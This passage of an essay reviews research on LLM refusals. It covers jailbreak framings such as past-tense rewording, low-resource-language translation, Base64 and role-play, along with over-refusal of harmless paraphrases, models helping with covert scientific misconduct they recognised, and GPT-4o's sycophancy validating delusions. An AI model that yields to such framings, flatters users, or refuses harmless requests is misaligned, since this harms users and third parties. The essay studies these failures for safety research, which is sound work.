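One of OpenAI's examples shows how hard these tests are to grade. A question about effective tactics for promoting racism was reworded to ask about tactics people had used in the past. Both Claude models replied with an overview of segregation laws, propaganda and pseudoscience. OpenAI counts this as a failure, but a history textbook would contain much the same material. In another example, o4-mini described the methods restaurant owners had used to fake their hygiene records, in enough detail for a dishonest owner to copy them. Putting a question in the past tense can change what the user is asking for, so answering it isn't always a mistake.

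In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) tested three flagship models from late 2025. They wrote 60 requests about harms familiar in Nigeria, such as local fraud schemes and tampering with utility meters. Native speakers wrote the Hausa versions. The table shows the percentage of safe replies in each language and tense.

| Model and language | Present | Past | Future |
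|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, English | 61.7 | 16.7 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.1, Hausa | 30.0 | 15.0 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, English | 26.7 | 8.3 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Hausa | 33.3 | 16.7 | 48.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, English | 40.0 | 15.0 | 56.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Hausa | 48.3 | 21.7 | 76.7 |

Every model did worst in the past tense, in both languages. The percentages aren't comparable with those from 2024, because the requests were different and some concerned milder wrongdoing, such as cheating in exams. The models answered most of these milder requests even in the present tense, which may partly reflect what their developers chose to allow. Replies were safer in the future tense than in the present tense, whereas the 2024 study found the opposite. But the 2024 study compared 20 future-tense attempts with a direct request.

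Said and Sani used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, and its ratings matched those of human experts on 86.7% of a sample of 270 replies. Its ratings of Gemini 3 Pro were somewhat lenient. On a smaller sample, it rated 26% of that model's replies safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% safe. Leniency towards one model wouldn't explain why all three did worst in the past tense.

Framing other than tense can also affect refusals. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 to write fallacious arguments, such as personal attacks, about 80 different claims. Claude and GPT refused far less often when the request looked like coaching. The claim itself mattered much less, with average refusal rates between 19.3% and 30.3% across all 80. The harm is mild, and a debate coach has a better reason than a propagandist to want an example of a bad argument, so framing should probably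 have some effect, although anyone can phrase a request as coaching.

### Languages with little safety data

Developers have plenty of English text to train on but very little in what researchers call low-resource languages, such as Igala, which has about two million speakers in West Africa. Andriushchenko and Flammarion believed that refusal training carried over well between languages, because models represent the same idea similarly in each. More recent evidence suggests that it carries over much less well to low-resource languages.

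*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) compared 23 languages. On average, models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in moderate-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They still answered harmless requests, so they hadn't simply stopped following instructions.

The models' activations also still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers measured this by AUC, the probability that a random harmful request gets a higher harm score than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5, and most languages scored above 0.85, but the harm signal was smaller in low-resource languages. It is still unclear whether the refusal direction itself is the same in every language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) points out that the main study claiming universality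 included only one unambiguously low-resource language, Yoruba.

A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request may still give a harmless reply, because it may have misunderstood the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) asked models to summarise in English the aim of harmful requests. Four small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, identified 99.2% of the aims when the requests were in English, but between 10.0% and 48.4% for requests in four lower-resource languages.

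The same small models gave fewer harmful answers in those four languages, 52.7% compared with 64.3% in English. Much of this drop came from incompetence rather than better safety. Refusals made up 70.1% of the models' non-harmful answers in English, but between 23.3% and 60.8% in the six other languages tested, where many of the rest were failed attempts to answer. Larger and commercial models mostly refused. Counting only refusals can therefore understate a model's safety, while counting only harmful answers can overstate it.

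When OpenAI translated requests into languages such as Guaraní, it also found that the Claude 4 models sometimes resisted, apparently because they didn't understand them. A later model that understood Guaraní better would lose this accidental protection, as GPT-4 lost the protection GPT-3.5 Turbo had against requests in Base64.

Results vary among commercial models. *LSR* (2026) estimated that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. It used only 14 requests per language, so one reply changes a language's refusal rate by seven percentage points. In Said and Sani's larger test, GPT-5.1 responded safely less often in Hausa than in English, Claude Opus 4.5 did so more often, and Gemini 3 Pro did so about as often.

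In a 2023 study cited by Said and Sani, translating requests into low-resource languages got harmful answers from GPT-4 79% of the time. Said and Sani hypothesize that developers have since partly closed this language gap, and that Claude refuses more when it is uncertain.

People can encounter this gap without trying to trick a model. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) measures the difference between English and Somali in open models without optimising the prompts, since Somali speakers may just be using their own language. Developers' own tests can miss such differences. For example, Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 cover seven languages, which leaves out nearly all low-resource ones.

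### Harmless questions and their paraphrases

Sensitivity to wording also causes over-refusal. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied models that answer a harmless question but refuse a close paraphrase of it. They took 2,000 prompts from existing over-refusal tests and had five paraphrases written for each. Filtering for similar meaning, different wording and moderate apparent risk left roughly 10,000 prompts.

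Their method starts from the prompts a model refused. For each refused prompt *r*, it finds the five accepted prompts closest in meaning and calculates how differently the model processed them:

$$\mathrm{CI}(r)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{a}\big(0.4\,D(a,r)+0.1\,P(a,r)+0.5\,S(a,r)\big)$$

*a* is one of the five accepted prompts. *D* is the difference in meaning between the two prompts' tokens, *P* is the difference in the probabilities the model assigned to those tokens, and *S* is the difference in how surprising each prompt was overall, given the model's predictions. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts that scored at least 0.75.

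| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Confusion rate among refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| o3 | 8.15% | 29.7% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same number of harmless prompts, 499 and 500. But about 204 of Mistral's refusals met the threshold, compared with two of Qwen's. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Qwen's refusals were much more consistent across similar wordings.

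The metric doesn't fully support that conclusion. The score rises when the model processes two prompts differently, so a model could score low even if it refused one of two nearly identical prompts and answered the other, which would be especially inconsistent. The five neighbours can also come from anywhere in the collection, so they needn't be paraphrases of the refused prompt. A simpler measure, which the study doesn't report, would be the share of paraphrase groups in which the model answered some versions and refused others.

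Anonto and colleagues also claim that confusion is concentrated among prompts that don't look risky. Their breakdown for Mistral gives little support for this. Among paraphrases with similar meanings and few shared words, the confusion rate was 27.3% for low-risk prompts and 27.8% for high-risk ones, based on about 11 and 18 refusals respectively. The clearest result is that all the models refused some prompts the researchers had selected as harmless, and Llama 2 refused most of them.

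### Whether developers can patch the gaps

Once developers know about a weak spot, they can often fix it. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, apparently because Anthropic had trained it on them. Machine-generated suffixes that worked on 47% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo worked on only 1% with GPT-4o. By 2025, OpenAI found that its own reasoning models and Anthropic's largely resisted older attacks, such as elaborate role-play personas.

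The objection is that the list of possible wordings is endless. Twenty framings in 100 languages and ten formats would give 20,000 versions of every request, even if the other words stayed the same. Wei and colleagues found that combinations of simple jailbreak methods worked best, and combinations are the hardest to list. Claude v1.3's resistance to role-play didn't protect it from other methods, and it had a drawback, since the model also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format.

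A model doesn't need an example of every wording, though, if each example teaches it about many others. The past-tense training carried over to requests that weren't in the new data, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't test whether it carried over to another language or framing. The original refusal training evidently hadn't carried over from the present tense to the past.

Said and Sani want developers to train models by rewarding the same response to every version of a harmful request, an approach they call invariant alignment. Someone would still have to produce the versions and decide which ones are requests for the same thing, which can be difficult, as the question about racism shows.

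The past-tense gap has also lasted surprisingly long. Researchers publicised it in 2024 and showed that a few hundred training examples could greatly reduce it in one model. Yet it was the main weakness OpenAI found in the Claude 4 models in 2025, and a large one in all three flagship models that Said and Sani tested later that year. Developers may not have trained against it, or they may have decided that closing it was not worth refusing more history questions. o3's better performance suggests that reasoning about a request can help, although the earlier o1 models also reasoned and mostly failed.

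Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest checking the model's answer as well as the question. Dangerous instructions look much the same whether the user asked about the past or the present, so a checker wouldn't need to anticipate every wording of the question. But it would need to be able to read the answer, and Wei and colleagues warned that a checker less capable than the main model could miss harmful text in Base64.

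## Harms missing from the policy and the training data

A husband can ask a model in plain English to help him keep his wife locked out of her own phone. The request is unambiguous, but the model might still help him if its rules about phones cover only intruders.

### The coverage argument

The claim that safeguards cover only the harms someone anticipated can mean three things. A harm may be unlisted, meaning that the safety policy doesn't include it. A policy against breaking into devices, for instance, may not cover locking out their owners. A harm may be in the policy but untrained, meaning that no training example deals with it. A policy might forbid helping people to control their partners, while all the examples are about money and threats. Or a harm may be unrecognised, meaning that the model doesn't detect it, whatever the policy contains. The model would then treat the husband's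 question as routine technical support.

The argument for the claim has five premises:

1. Before post-training, a language model answers most harmful requests, so its refusals come mainly from post-training.
2. Post-training teaches the model to refuse through examples and rewards.
3. Developers choose the examples and rewards to match their policy.
4. The policy contains only harms that someone anticipated.
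5. What a model learns from an example applies only to the kind of harm in that example.

If all five are true, the model will refuse only anticipated harms. The first three are roughly right. The base version of Llama-2-7B, for example, gave harmful replies to about two-thirds of Qi and colleagues' instructions. The fourth is a little too strong, since a policy can include a catch-all rule, like the one against "other" harm that DeepMind gave Sparrow. But a catch-all rule has no obvious set of examples, so it helps only if the model can work out what it covers.

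The fifth premise is therefore the important one. The reply to it is that a model may already have a general concept of harm before refusal training starts, because it has read about a great deal of cruelty and fraud. Refusal training then only has to connect that concept to refusal, which a limited set of examples might do. Arditi and colleagues found that requests about fraud and explosives activate the same internal direction, which fits this account. If the reply is right, a model can refuse requests involving harms missing from the policy or the training data, but only if it recognises those harms.

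Researchers could test directly whether refusal extends to new harms by leaving a whole category of harm out of a model's refusal training and then asking the model for help with it. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model, because its developer has already trained it to refuse requests involving many harms and doesn't publish the examples. But they can train a model to refuse something no developer would have covered.

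### Teaching models to refuse rivers

Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, taught models to refuse questions about harmless subjects, such as rivers. Models normally answer such questions, so any refusals had to come from the technique under test. This would not have been true of a subject like weapons, because the models would have refused many of the questions before the experiment began.

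Their benchmark, SELECT, takes its subjects from a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as "the Nile is a river" and "a river is a body of water". The researchers started from five broad concepts (products, people, places, organisations and creative works) and followed the links downwards for up to six levels, which gave them 394 concepts. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each one. The researchers used 30 for testing and the rest for training or as examples.

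They then made a model refuse one concept at a time, such as rivers, and measured three percentages. The abstention rate is the share of questions about the concept itself that the model declines. Generalisation is the share it declines about narrower concepts, such as the Nile. Specificity is the share it still answers about broader and neighbouring concepts, such as bodies of water and oceans. A model that refuses everything would score 100% on the first two measures and 0% on specificity.

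The researchers compared five techniques:

- **Instruction:** they told the model to decline anything about the concept.
- **Instruction with examples:** they added six worked examples and asked the model to reason before answering.
- **Activation steering:** they checked the model's activations for signs of the concept and, if they found any, added a refusal direction.
- **Fine-tuning:** they trained the model on refusals about the concept and ordinary answers about other things.
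- **Fine-tuning and preference training:** they trained the fine-tuned model further on pairs of responses, one better than the other.

They tried all five on four open models from 2024, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives averages over those four models.

| Technique | Abstention rate | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 78% | 54% | 79% |
| Instruction with examples | 92% | 72% | 67% |
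| Activation steering | 87% | 61% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning | 87% | 79% | 69% |
| Fine-tuning and preference training | 63% | 46% | 85% |

Every technique worked less well on narrower concepts, but fine-tuning lost only 7 percentage points, while the others lost 17 to 26. When the researchers instructed or steered Llama-3.1, its refusals fell by 20 to 60% between concepts one step below the target and those five steps below. After fine-tuning, refusals stayed level or rose.

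The comparison gives fine-tuning an advantage, because its training data included 20 questions about the concept and 20 about narrower concepts. Only the plain instruction had no narrower examples, and its generalisation ranged from 6% in Gemma-2 2B to 88% in Mistral 7B. GPT-4o, which the researchers could only instruct, declined 98% of questions about the concept and 69% about narrower ones.

Vasisht and colleagues asked the models true-or-false questions about whether each narrower concept belonged to the broader one. Wrong answers could explain only about 35% of the failures. In most of the rest, the model could correctly classify the narrower concept but still answered questions about it, much as Zhao and colleagues' models could detect harm and still comply.

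These results count against the strict form of the fifth premise, because even an instruction without examples extended to more than half of the questions about narrower concepts. The results fit the weaker claim that protection decreases as requests get further from what the developer covered, at least when the developer relies on instructions or steering.

In SELECT's specificity test, fine-tuned models declined 31% of questions about concepts broader than or neighbouring the ones they were trained to refuse. These refusals count as errors because the concepts, such as oceans, are harmless. If the neighbouring concepts had been unlisted harms, the same refusals would have been useful protection. Some of a model's correct refusals of unlisted harms could therefore come from refusing too broadly, which would also make it refuse harmless questions.

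Spillover was even greater for combinations of concepts. Many real harms combine things that are harmless separately, so the researchers also tested 156 combinations, such as dumping plastics in rivers. Fine-tuned models declined 90% of questions about narrower versions of these combinations, but they answered only 48% of questions about broader or neighbouring ones.

SELECT is mainly evidence about untrained harms, where the policy names a category and the model has to apply it to new members. It can't show whether a general concept of harm would help, because rivers are harmless. Testing that requires a real harm that developers have probably neglected.

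### Research misconduct

Scientific misconduct, such as inventing data or hiding how a study was done, is plausibly missing from both the policy and the training data. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results for 13 categories of disallowed content, including hate, extremism and violent crime, but none is specifically about research. Developers may still have included some examples of misconduct in their training data, and training against fraud probably covers some types of misconduct.

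Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, used SciIntBench, a set of 1,350 requests. It has 270 scenarios from machine learning, biomedicine and the social sciences, each in five versions. Four versions are requests for help with the same misconduct, ranging from "most overt" to "most covert", and the fifth is a request for legitimate help with the same research. In a covert version, the user might ask the model to make a methods section more concise while leaving out that the training images were synthetic.

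The eight models were GPT-5.4, the older GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3.5 Plus and Qwen 2.5 72B. On average they refused 58% of the misconduct requests and 2% of the legitimate ones. If safeguards covered only listed harms and this harm was unlisted, the two rates should have been about the same.

The average covers four versions of the requests, and refusal rates differed widely between them. The models refused 85% of the most overt requests but only 33% of the most covert. To check whether the models had recognized the problem, the researchers asked them in separate conversations whether fulfilling each request would be misconduct. They identified 98% of the most overt requests and 91% of the most covert as misconduct. Yet they helped with 66% of the most covert requests that they identified this way. With all four versions combined,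 this share ranged from 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 72.5% for GPT-4o.

Failure to recognise the harm seems to explain little of this, though the 91% probably overstates how often the models recognise it. Asking a model whether something is misconduct prompts it to look for misconduct, and the models also said yes to about a quarter of the legitimate requests. Meguimtsop and Acuna acknowledge that a correct answer in one conversation doesn't prove that the model notices the problem while doing the task in another.

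The researchers next tested whether four features of a request affect refusal. For each feature, they chose 50 requests and had Claude Fable 5.1 change that feature while keeping the misconduct the same. It refused to rewrite 40 of the 200. The researchers removed rewrites that missed the intended feature or changed another important one, which left 116. They sent the original and edited versions to all eight models.

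| Change to the request | Number of requests | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the action is acceptable, instead of telling the model to do it | 32 | 52% | 88% |
| States the facts that the text would hide | 32 | 49% | 65% |
| States the user's personal motive | 39 | 55% | 63% |
| Gives a better document as the goal, instead of misleading people | 13 | 44% | 41% |

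The first change had the largest effect, but it also changed the model's task from producing the misleading paragraph to judging whether it is acceptable to leave out the synthetic images. Answering "no" fully addresses that question, while refusing to produce the paragraph gives the user nothing. The result is therefore of little use for working out how to stop a dishonest researcher, who wants the paragraph. It does suggest that models apply their knowledge of research ethics more readily when judging an action than when editing a document.

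Refusals rose by 16 percentage points when the request stated the facts that would be hidden from readers. This comparison is cleaner because the task was still to write the same misleading text. The small drop in the last row could easily be due to chance, since only 13 requests passed the checks.

Meguimtsop and Acuna also tried two system prompts, which are instructions a developer gives the model before the conversation starts. The first told the model to assess whether the request would facilitate research misconduct before responding. The second listed ten principles of responsible research. The first prompt raised refusals of misconduct requests from 58% to 87% and refusals of legitimate requests from 2% to 6%. The second raised them to 86% and 4%. The benefit varied greatly between models. With the first prompt, refusals of the most covert requests rose from 8.5% to 86% in DeepSeek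 V3.2 but only from 5.6% to 31.1% in Llama 4 Maverick.

When the researchers supplied similar principles in the recognition test, the models got no better at identifying misconduct, so the system prompts probably worked by getting models to apply what they could already recognise. But both prompts are about research misconduct, so someone had to anticipate that harm to write them. Writing a prompt is still much less work than collecting thousands of examples, and training on principles is meant to make models check for harms without a separate reminder for each one.

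### Emotional reliance and delusions

Some harms develop in conversations where the user, unlike a dishonest researcher, makes no forbidden request for the model to refuse. For example, a lonely user might tell a chatbot that he prefers it to real people, or a frightened user might say that aircraft are stealing her thoughts. The harm comes from a reply that encourages the attachment or confirms the belief.

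*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) calls delusions of this kind "AI-associated delusions." The term does not imply a diagnosis or that the chatbot caused the delusions. The AI is often part of the delusion. Documented cases include people with existing psychotic or mood disorders, people who were isolated or short of sleep, and some with no psychiatric history.

OpenAI knew about part of this risk early. While testing GPT-4o, it saw users forming emotional relationships with the model and warned of "emotional reliance" in a report that AllSides (2024) described that August. But OpenAI didn't turn the warning into a safety test that every new model had to pass.

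OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update, released on 25 April 2025, that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models, already discouraged sycophancy.

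OpenAI's training had also made the problem worse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model was therefore learning to be sycophantic, whereas the coverage argument assumes that a model has learned nothing about a missing harm.

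The commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* complains that OpenAI tests only "for particular things, not for worrisome things in general". This applies the coverage argument to testing, where I think it is hard to dispute.

A model may apply what it has learned to a new harm, but a test measures only what its designers included. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't predict every issue and that its tests will sometimes lag behind what the company learns from real use.

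Later in 2025, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, as Landymore reports in *Delusional Thinking*. On 27 October, more than a year after the warning about GPT-4o, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that OpenAI was adding two subjects to its standard safety tests for future models: emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies that don't involve suicide, such as psychosis and mania.

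The addendum published the same day compares the August and October versions of GPT-5. The table shows the percentage of safe responses in the two new categories and three older ones.

| Category | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7 | 97.6 |
| Mental health (new) | 27.3 | 92.6 |
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4 | 93.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 78.2 | 83.4 |
| Extremism | 93.3 | 92.5 |

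OpenAI built all these tests around difficult cases that its existing models had handled badly, so the scores don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. The company estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment. Still, the August model scored between 65% and 93% in the eleven older categories, well above its scores in the new ones. Part of that difference may be because the older tests targeted earlier models' failures, and the rest is consistent with the coverage argument.

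The scores rose quickly once OpenAI had defined the behaviour it wanted. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal responses and others by rating the models' replies. OpenAI taught the model to encourage real-world relationships and to respond to a frightened user's distress without confirming the user's delusion.

Clinicians' ratings show a smaller improvement than the automatic tests. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesired responses than with GPT-4o on emotional reliance and 39% fewer on mental health. In the automatic tests, unsafe responses fell by 95% and 90%, respectively, compared with the August version of GPT-5. That version should have been harder to improve on, since OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the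 clinicians rated different conversations and agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. But the gap could also arise because a model can learn its developer's definition of a good response more thoroughly than it learns what a clinician would want.

OpenAI now routinely tests how its models handle mental health and emotional reliance. Both subjects appear in the *GPT-5.1 system card*, and by August 2026 the company was testing them in long conversations with simulated users who try to provoke bad replies. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), 98.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with the policy on mental health and 96.1% with the policy on emotional reliance. Its score for self-harm, which OpenAI has tested for much longer, was 90.1%, a significant drop from its predecessor's 96.7%. These tests count every message in a conversation, so the scores can't be compared with those from 2025.

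The policy has also become more explicit. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age. For teenagers, the company also trains it not to engage in romantic role-play or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among under-18s. But in October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media judged the product as a whole and called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

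Emotional reliance is a poor example of an unanticipated harm, because OpenAI had identified it and had researchers studying it before the April update. But OpenAI had no test for it that could stop a release, and no training that rewarded the right response. A filter that takes an updated policy as input could shorten the delay in addressing such harms, but only after someone has decided what the policy should require.

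### Listing what is allowed

A developer could list permitted uses instead of harms and have the model reject everything else. For example, a bank's chatbot that answers only questions about accounts doesn't need a rule about explosives.

*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "scoping" for restricting a model to a set of allowed topics. A scoped model has to recognise whether a request is on an allowed topic, reject it if not, and still do the allowed tasks well. In principle, rejecting everything else covers harms that nobody has thought of. But the model has to learn this rule from a limited set of rejected requests, and it may not generalise to requests unlike those.

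In one experiment, the researchers trained Mistral-7B to accept six kinds of language task, such as summarising articles and writing stories, and to reject maths problems and program execution. They then tested it on kinds of request that the training hadn't included, such as biology questions. In a second experiment, they swapped the accepted and rejected tasks.

The researchers compared a system prompt with several kinds of training. Circuit breakers alter the model's activations on requests it should reject so that it can't answer them normally, while leaving its activations on allowed requests mostly unchanged. A probe is a small separate classifier that uses the model's activations to determine whether the model should answer. The table shows the percentage of requests rejected.

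| Method | Language tasks allowed: new kinds | Language tasks allowed: allowed requests | Maths and programs allowed: new kinds | Maths and programs allowed: allowed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 42 | 10 | 28 | 16 |
| Fine-tuning | 28 | 1 | 52 | 0 |
| Preference training | 54 | 1 | 78 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 54 | 7 | 64 | 26 |
| Circuit breakers | 79 | 10 | 96 | 16 |
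| Probe | 91 | 19 | 93 | 4 |

An ideal model would reject all of the new kinds of request and none of the allowed ones. Fine-tuning is the method closest to ordinary refusal training, and the fine-tuned model wrongly rejected very few allowed requests. It rejected 95% of the maths and programming requests it had learned to reject in the first experiment, but only 28% of the new kinds. This is close to what the fifth premise of the coverage argument predicts.

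The variety of rejected examples helps explain the result. They came from only two kinds of task in the first experiment but six in the second, where fine-tuning rejected 52% of the new kinds. In separate tests, Yunis and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved greatly as they added kinds of rejected task, while circuit breakers did relatively well with only a few.

Fine-tuning generalised much better in SELECT, where the new questions were about narrower examples of the refused concept. A biology question and a maths problem have little in common except that neither is on the allowed list. The similarity between different harms probably falls between these two cases. Poisoning and fraud are very different activities, but both hurt someone, and a model can use that similarity if it has learned to detect it.

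A general assistant can't simply adopt this design. Yunis and colleagues note that safety refusals usually involve a small set of requests to reject and a much larger set to accept, while scoping involves the opposite. The developer of a general assistant would have to list nearly everything people might legitimately want, and the assistant would wrongly refuse whatever the list left out. Even the probe, which was among the best methods at rejecting new kinds of request, wrongly rejected 19% of allowed requests in one experiment.

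Legitimate uses are also hard to anticipate. In its account of the sycophantic update, OpenAI said that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. A 2024 list of permitted uses might have left this out. Refusing these requests would have protected some users from unhealthy attachment, but it would also have turned away everyone else who wanted advice.

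A request on an allowed topic can also be harmful. An assistant that only helps scientists write papers would reject a question about explosives, but it would still have to decide how to respond when a user asks it not to mention the synthetic images in the methods section.

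## Ambiguous requests that harmless and harmful users word alike

A grieving son and a thief can use the same words to ask how to get into a locked phone. Even a model that recognises harm well and refuses reliably can't distinguish the two requests.

### The limit on what text can reveal

Suppose a model reads nothing but the request, and let *r* be the probability that it refuses a particular text. Everyone who sends that text faces the same *r*. The over-refusal rate is then the share of harmless senders whom the model refuses, which is *r*, and the under-refusal rate is the share of malicious senders whom it answers, which is 1 − *r*:

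$$\text{over-refusal} + \text{under-refusal} = r + (1-r) = 1$$

If a model always refuses a request that harmless and harmful users word identically, it refuses 100% of the harmless users and answers 0% of the harmful ones. If it refuses at random half the time, both rates are 50%. Further training can change the refusal rate, *r*, but it can't reduce the sum of these two error rates below 100%.

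*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes how a system that judges requests by content alone will restrict some legitimate users and let some harmful requests through, wherever it draws the line. Some systems also consider the user's circumstances, but they usually infer these from the request itself, where an adversary can make them up.

Many errors have nothing to do with this limit. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants that process images from the user's point of view, and checked separately whether each model understood what was harmful about a request. The models refused 50.2% of the harmful requests they understood and 24.4% of those they didn't. In one case, where the user wanted to record another person secretly, Gemini correctly identified the intent, the target and the loss of privacy, which was all the information it needed to refuse, but still suggested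 places to hide the camera.

The limit bears on the argument over where safeguards belong. In an essay summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of a model, and that a model nobody can misuse is as unrealistic as a computer nobody can misuse. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but argues that intervening in the model itself sometimes makes sense. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right about the locked phone. But a developer can still train a model to refuse a request that hardly anyone sends for a good reason, or one whose misuse would be catastrophic. Where to set the threshold for refusal depends on how common the misuse is and how much harm it would do.

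### A decision with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people send an identical request, and 10 of them are malicious. A full answer gives each harmless user 1 unit of benefit and lets each malicious user do 2,000 units of damage. A partial answer gives each harmless user 0.6 units of benefit and lets each malicious user do 100 units of damage. A refusal produces neither benefit nor damage.

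| Response | 9,990 harmless users | 10 malicious users | Average per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | +9,990 | −20,000 | −1.001 |
| Partial answer | +5,994 | −1,000 | +0.499 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Refusing is better than answering in full, even though 999 in every 1,000 users are harmless and could fairly complain that the model had misjudged them.

The same calculation gives a general threshold. Let *q* be the malicious share, *B* the benefit of a full answer to a harmless user and *H* the harm from a malicious one. A full answer is better than a refusal when

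$$(1-q)B - qH > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

With *B* = 1 and *H* = 2,000, the threshold is 1/2,001, or about 5 malicious users in 10,000. The example has twice that many.

A partial answer is better than a refusal when the share of malicious users is below 0.6/100.6, or about 60 in 10,000. A full answer adds 0.4 in benefit and 1,900 in harm over a partial one, so it is better than a partial answer only below 0.4/1,900.4, or about 2 in 10,000. The developer should therefore want a full answer for up to 2 malicious users in 10,000, a partial answer for 3 to 59, and a refusal for 60 or more. A model that can only answer fully or refuse would refuse everyone at 5 or more, which covers most of the range where a partial answer does some good.

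The result depends on assumptions that are hard to check. A refusal may harm a harmless user, for instance one who needs help urgently. If each of these refusals counted as a loss of 1, refusing everyone would average −0.999, almost exactly as bad as answering everyone in full. *H* should include only the damage that the answer adds. If the thief could find the same steps on a repair forum, most of the 2,000 would not count. Nobody knows the malicious share for a real request, and that share can change once malicious users learn which requests get answers.

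A partial answer is also possible only when the part that harmless users need can be separated from the part that does the damage. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI give the example of a question about the most effective strategies of car thieves. The company's policy permits a broad overview of well-known methods, which is enough for a worried car owner but of little use to a thief. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compares five types of response, including other compromises such as refusing with an explanation and redirecting the user to something safer.

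Models don't find this middle ground easily. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) showed 18 models pictures containing a written request for something illegal or dangerous, and asked them only to describe the picture. The ideal response described it and warned about the request without repeating the hazardous text. GPT-5-Nano did best, responding this way 12.9% of the time. GPT-5 did so 2.2% of the time and answered without a warning 97.2% of the time, while GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the time. These figures probably make the models look more dangerous than they were, because the pictures contained questions without answers, and reading out a question about bomb-making doesn't teach anyone to make a bomb.

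### The same information in different words

Most requests aren't worded identically, so a model can look for clues in a user's phrasing. Yuan and colleagues show how badly this can go with two requests for the same technical figures about igniting a material common in fireworks. The first reads like an engineering exercise, while the second more bluntly begins by asking the model to explain how to light the material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered the first in full and gave the second a one-line refusal. In its reasoning, it treated the first as a design calculation and the second as a request for help with an explosive or incendiary device.

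Yuan and colleagues label the engineering version dual-use and the blunter version malicious, although neither states a harmful purpose. They also can't see the user, so their labels describe what the text implies. They acknowledge that intent is "relatively subjective" and that their classifier tends to be strict, sometimes labeling arguably dual-use requests malicious. Either version could have come from a fireworks technician or from someone planning an attack, and the attacker would only need to try the engineering version to get everything o3 had withheld.

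Blunt wording might still be weak evidence of bad intent. If malicious users were twice as likely as harmless ones to phrase the request bluntly, the malicious share among blunt requests in the invented example would rise from 10 to about 20 in 10,000. That is still well within the range for a partial answer, so both versions should get the same treatment. Even this weak evidence would last only until malicious users learned to sound like engineers. After that, a stricter response to blunt wording would mostly affect harmless people who don't write like engineers.

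After safe-completion training, GPT-5 withheld the figures even from the engineering version, and offered a checklist of specifications to request from suppliers.

### How researchers test for over-refusal

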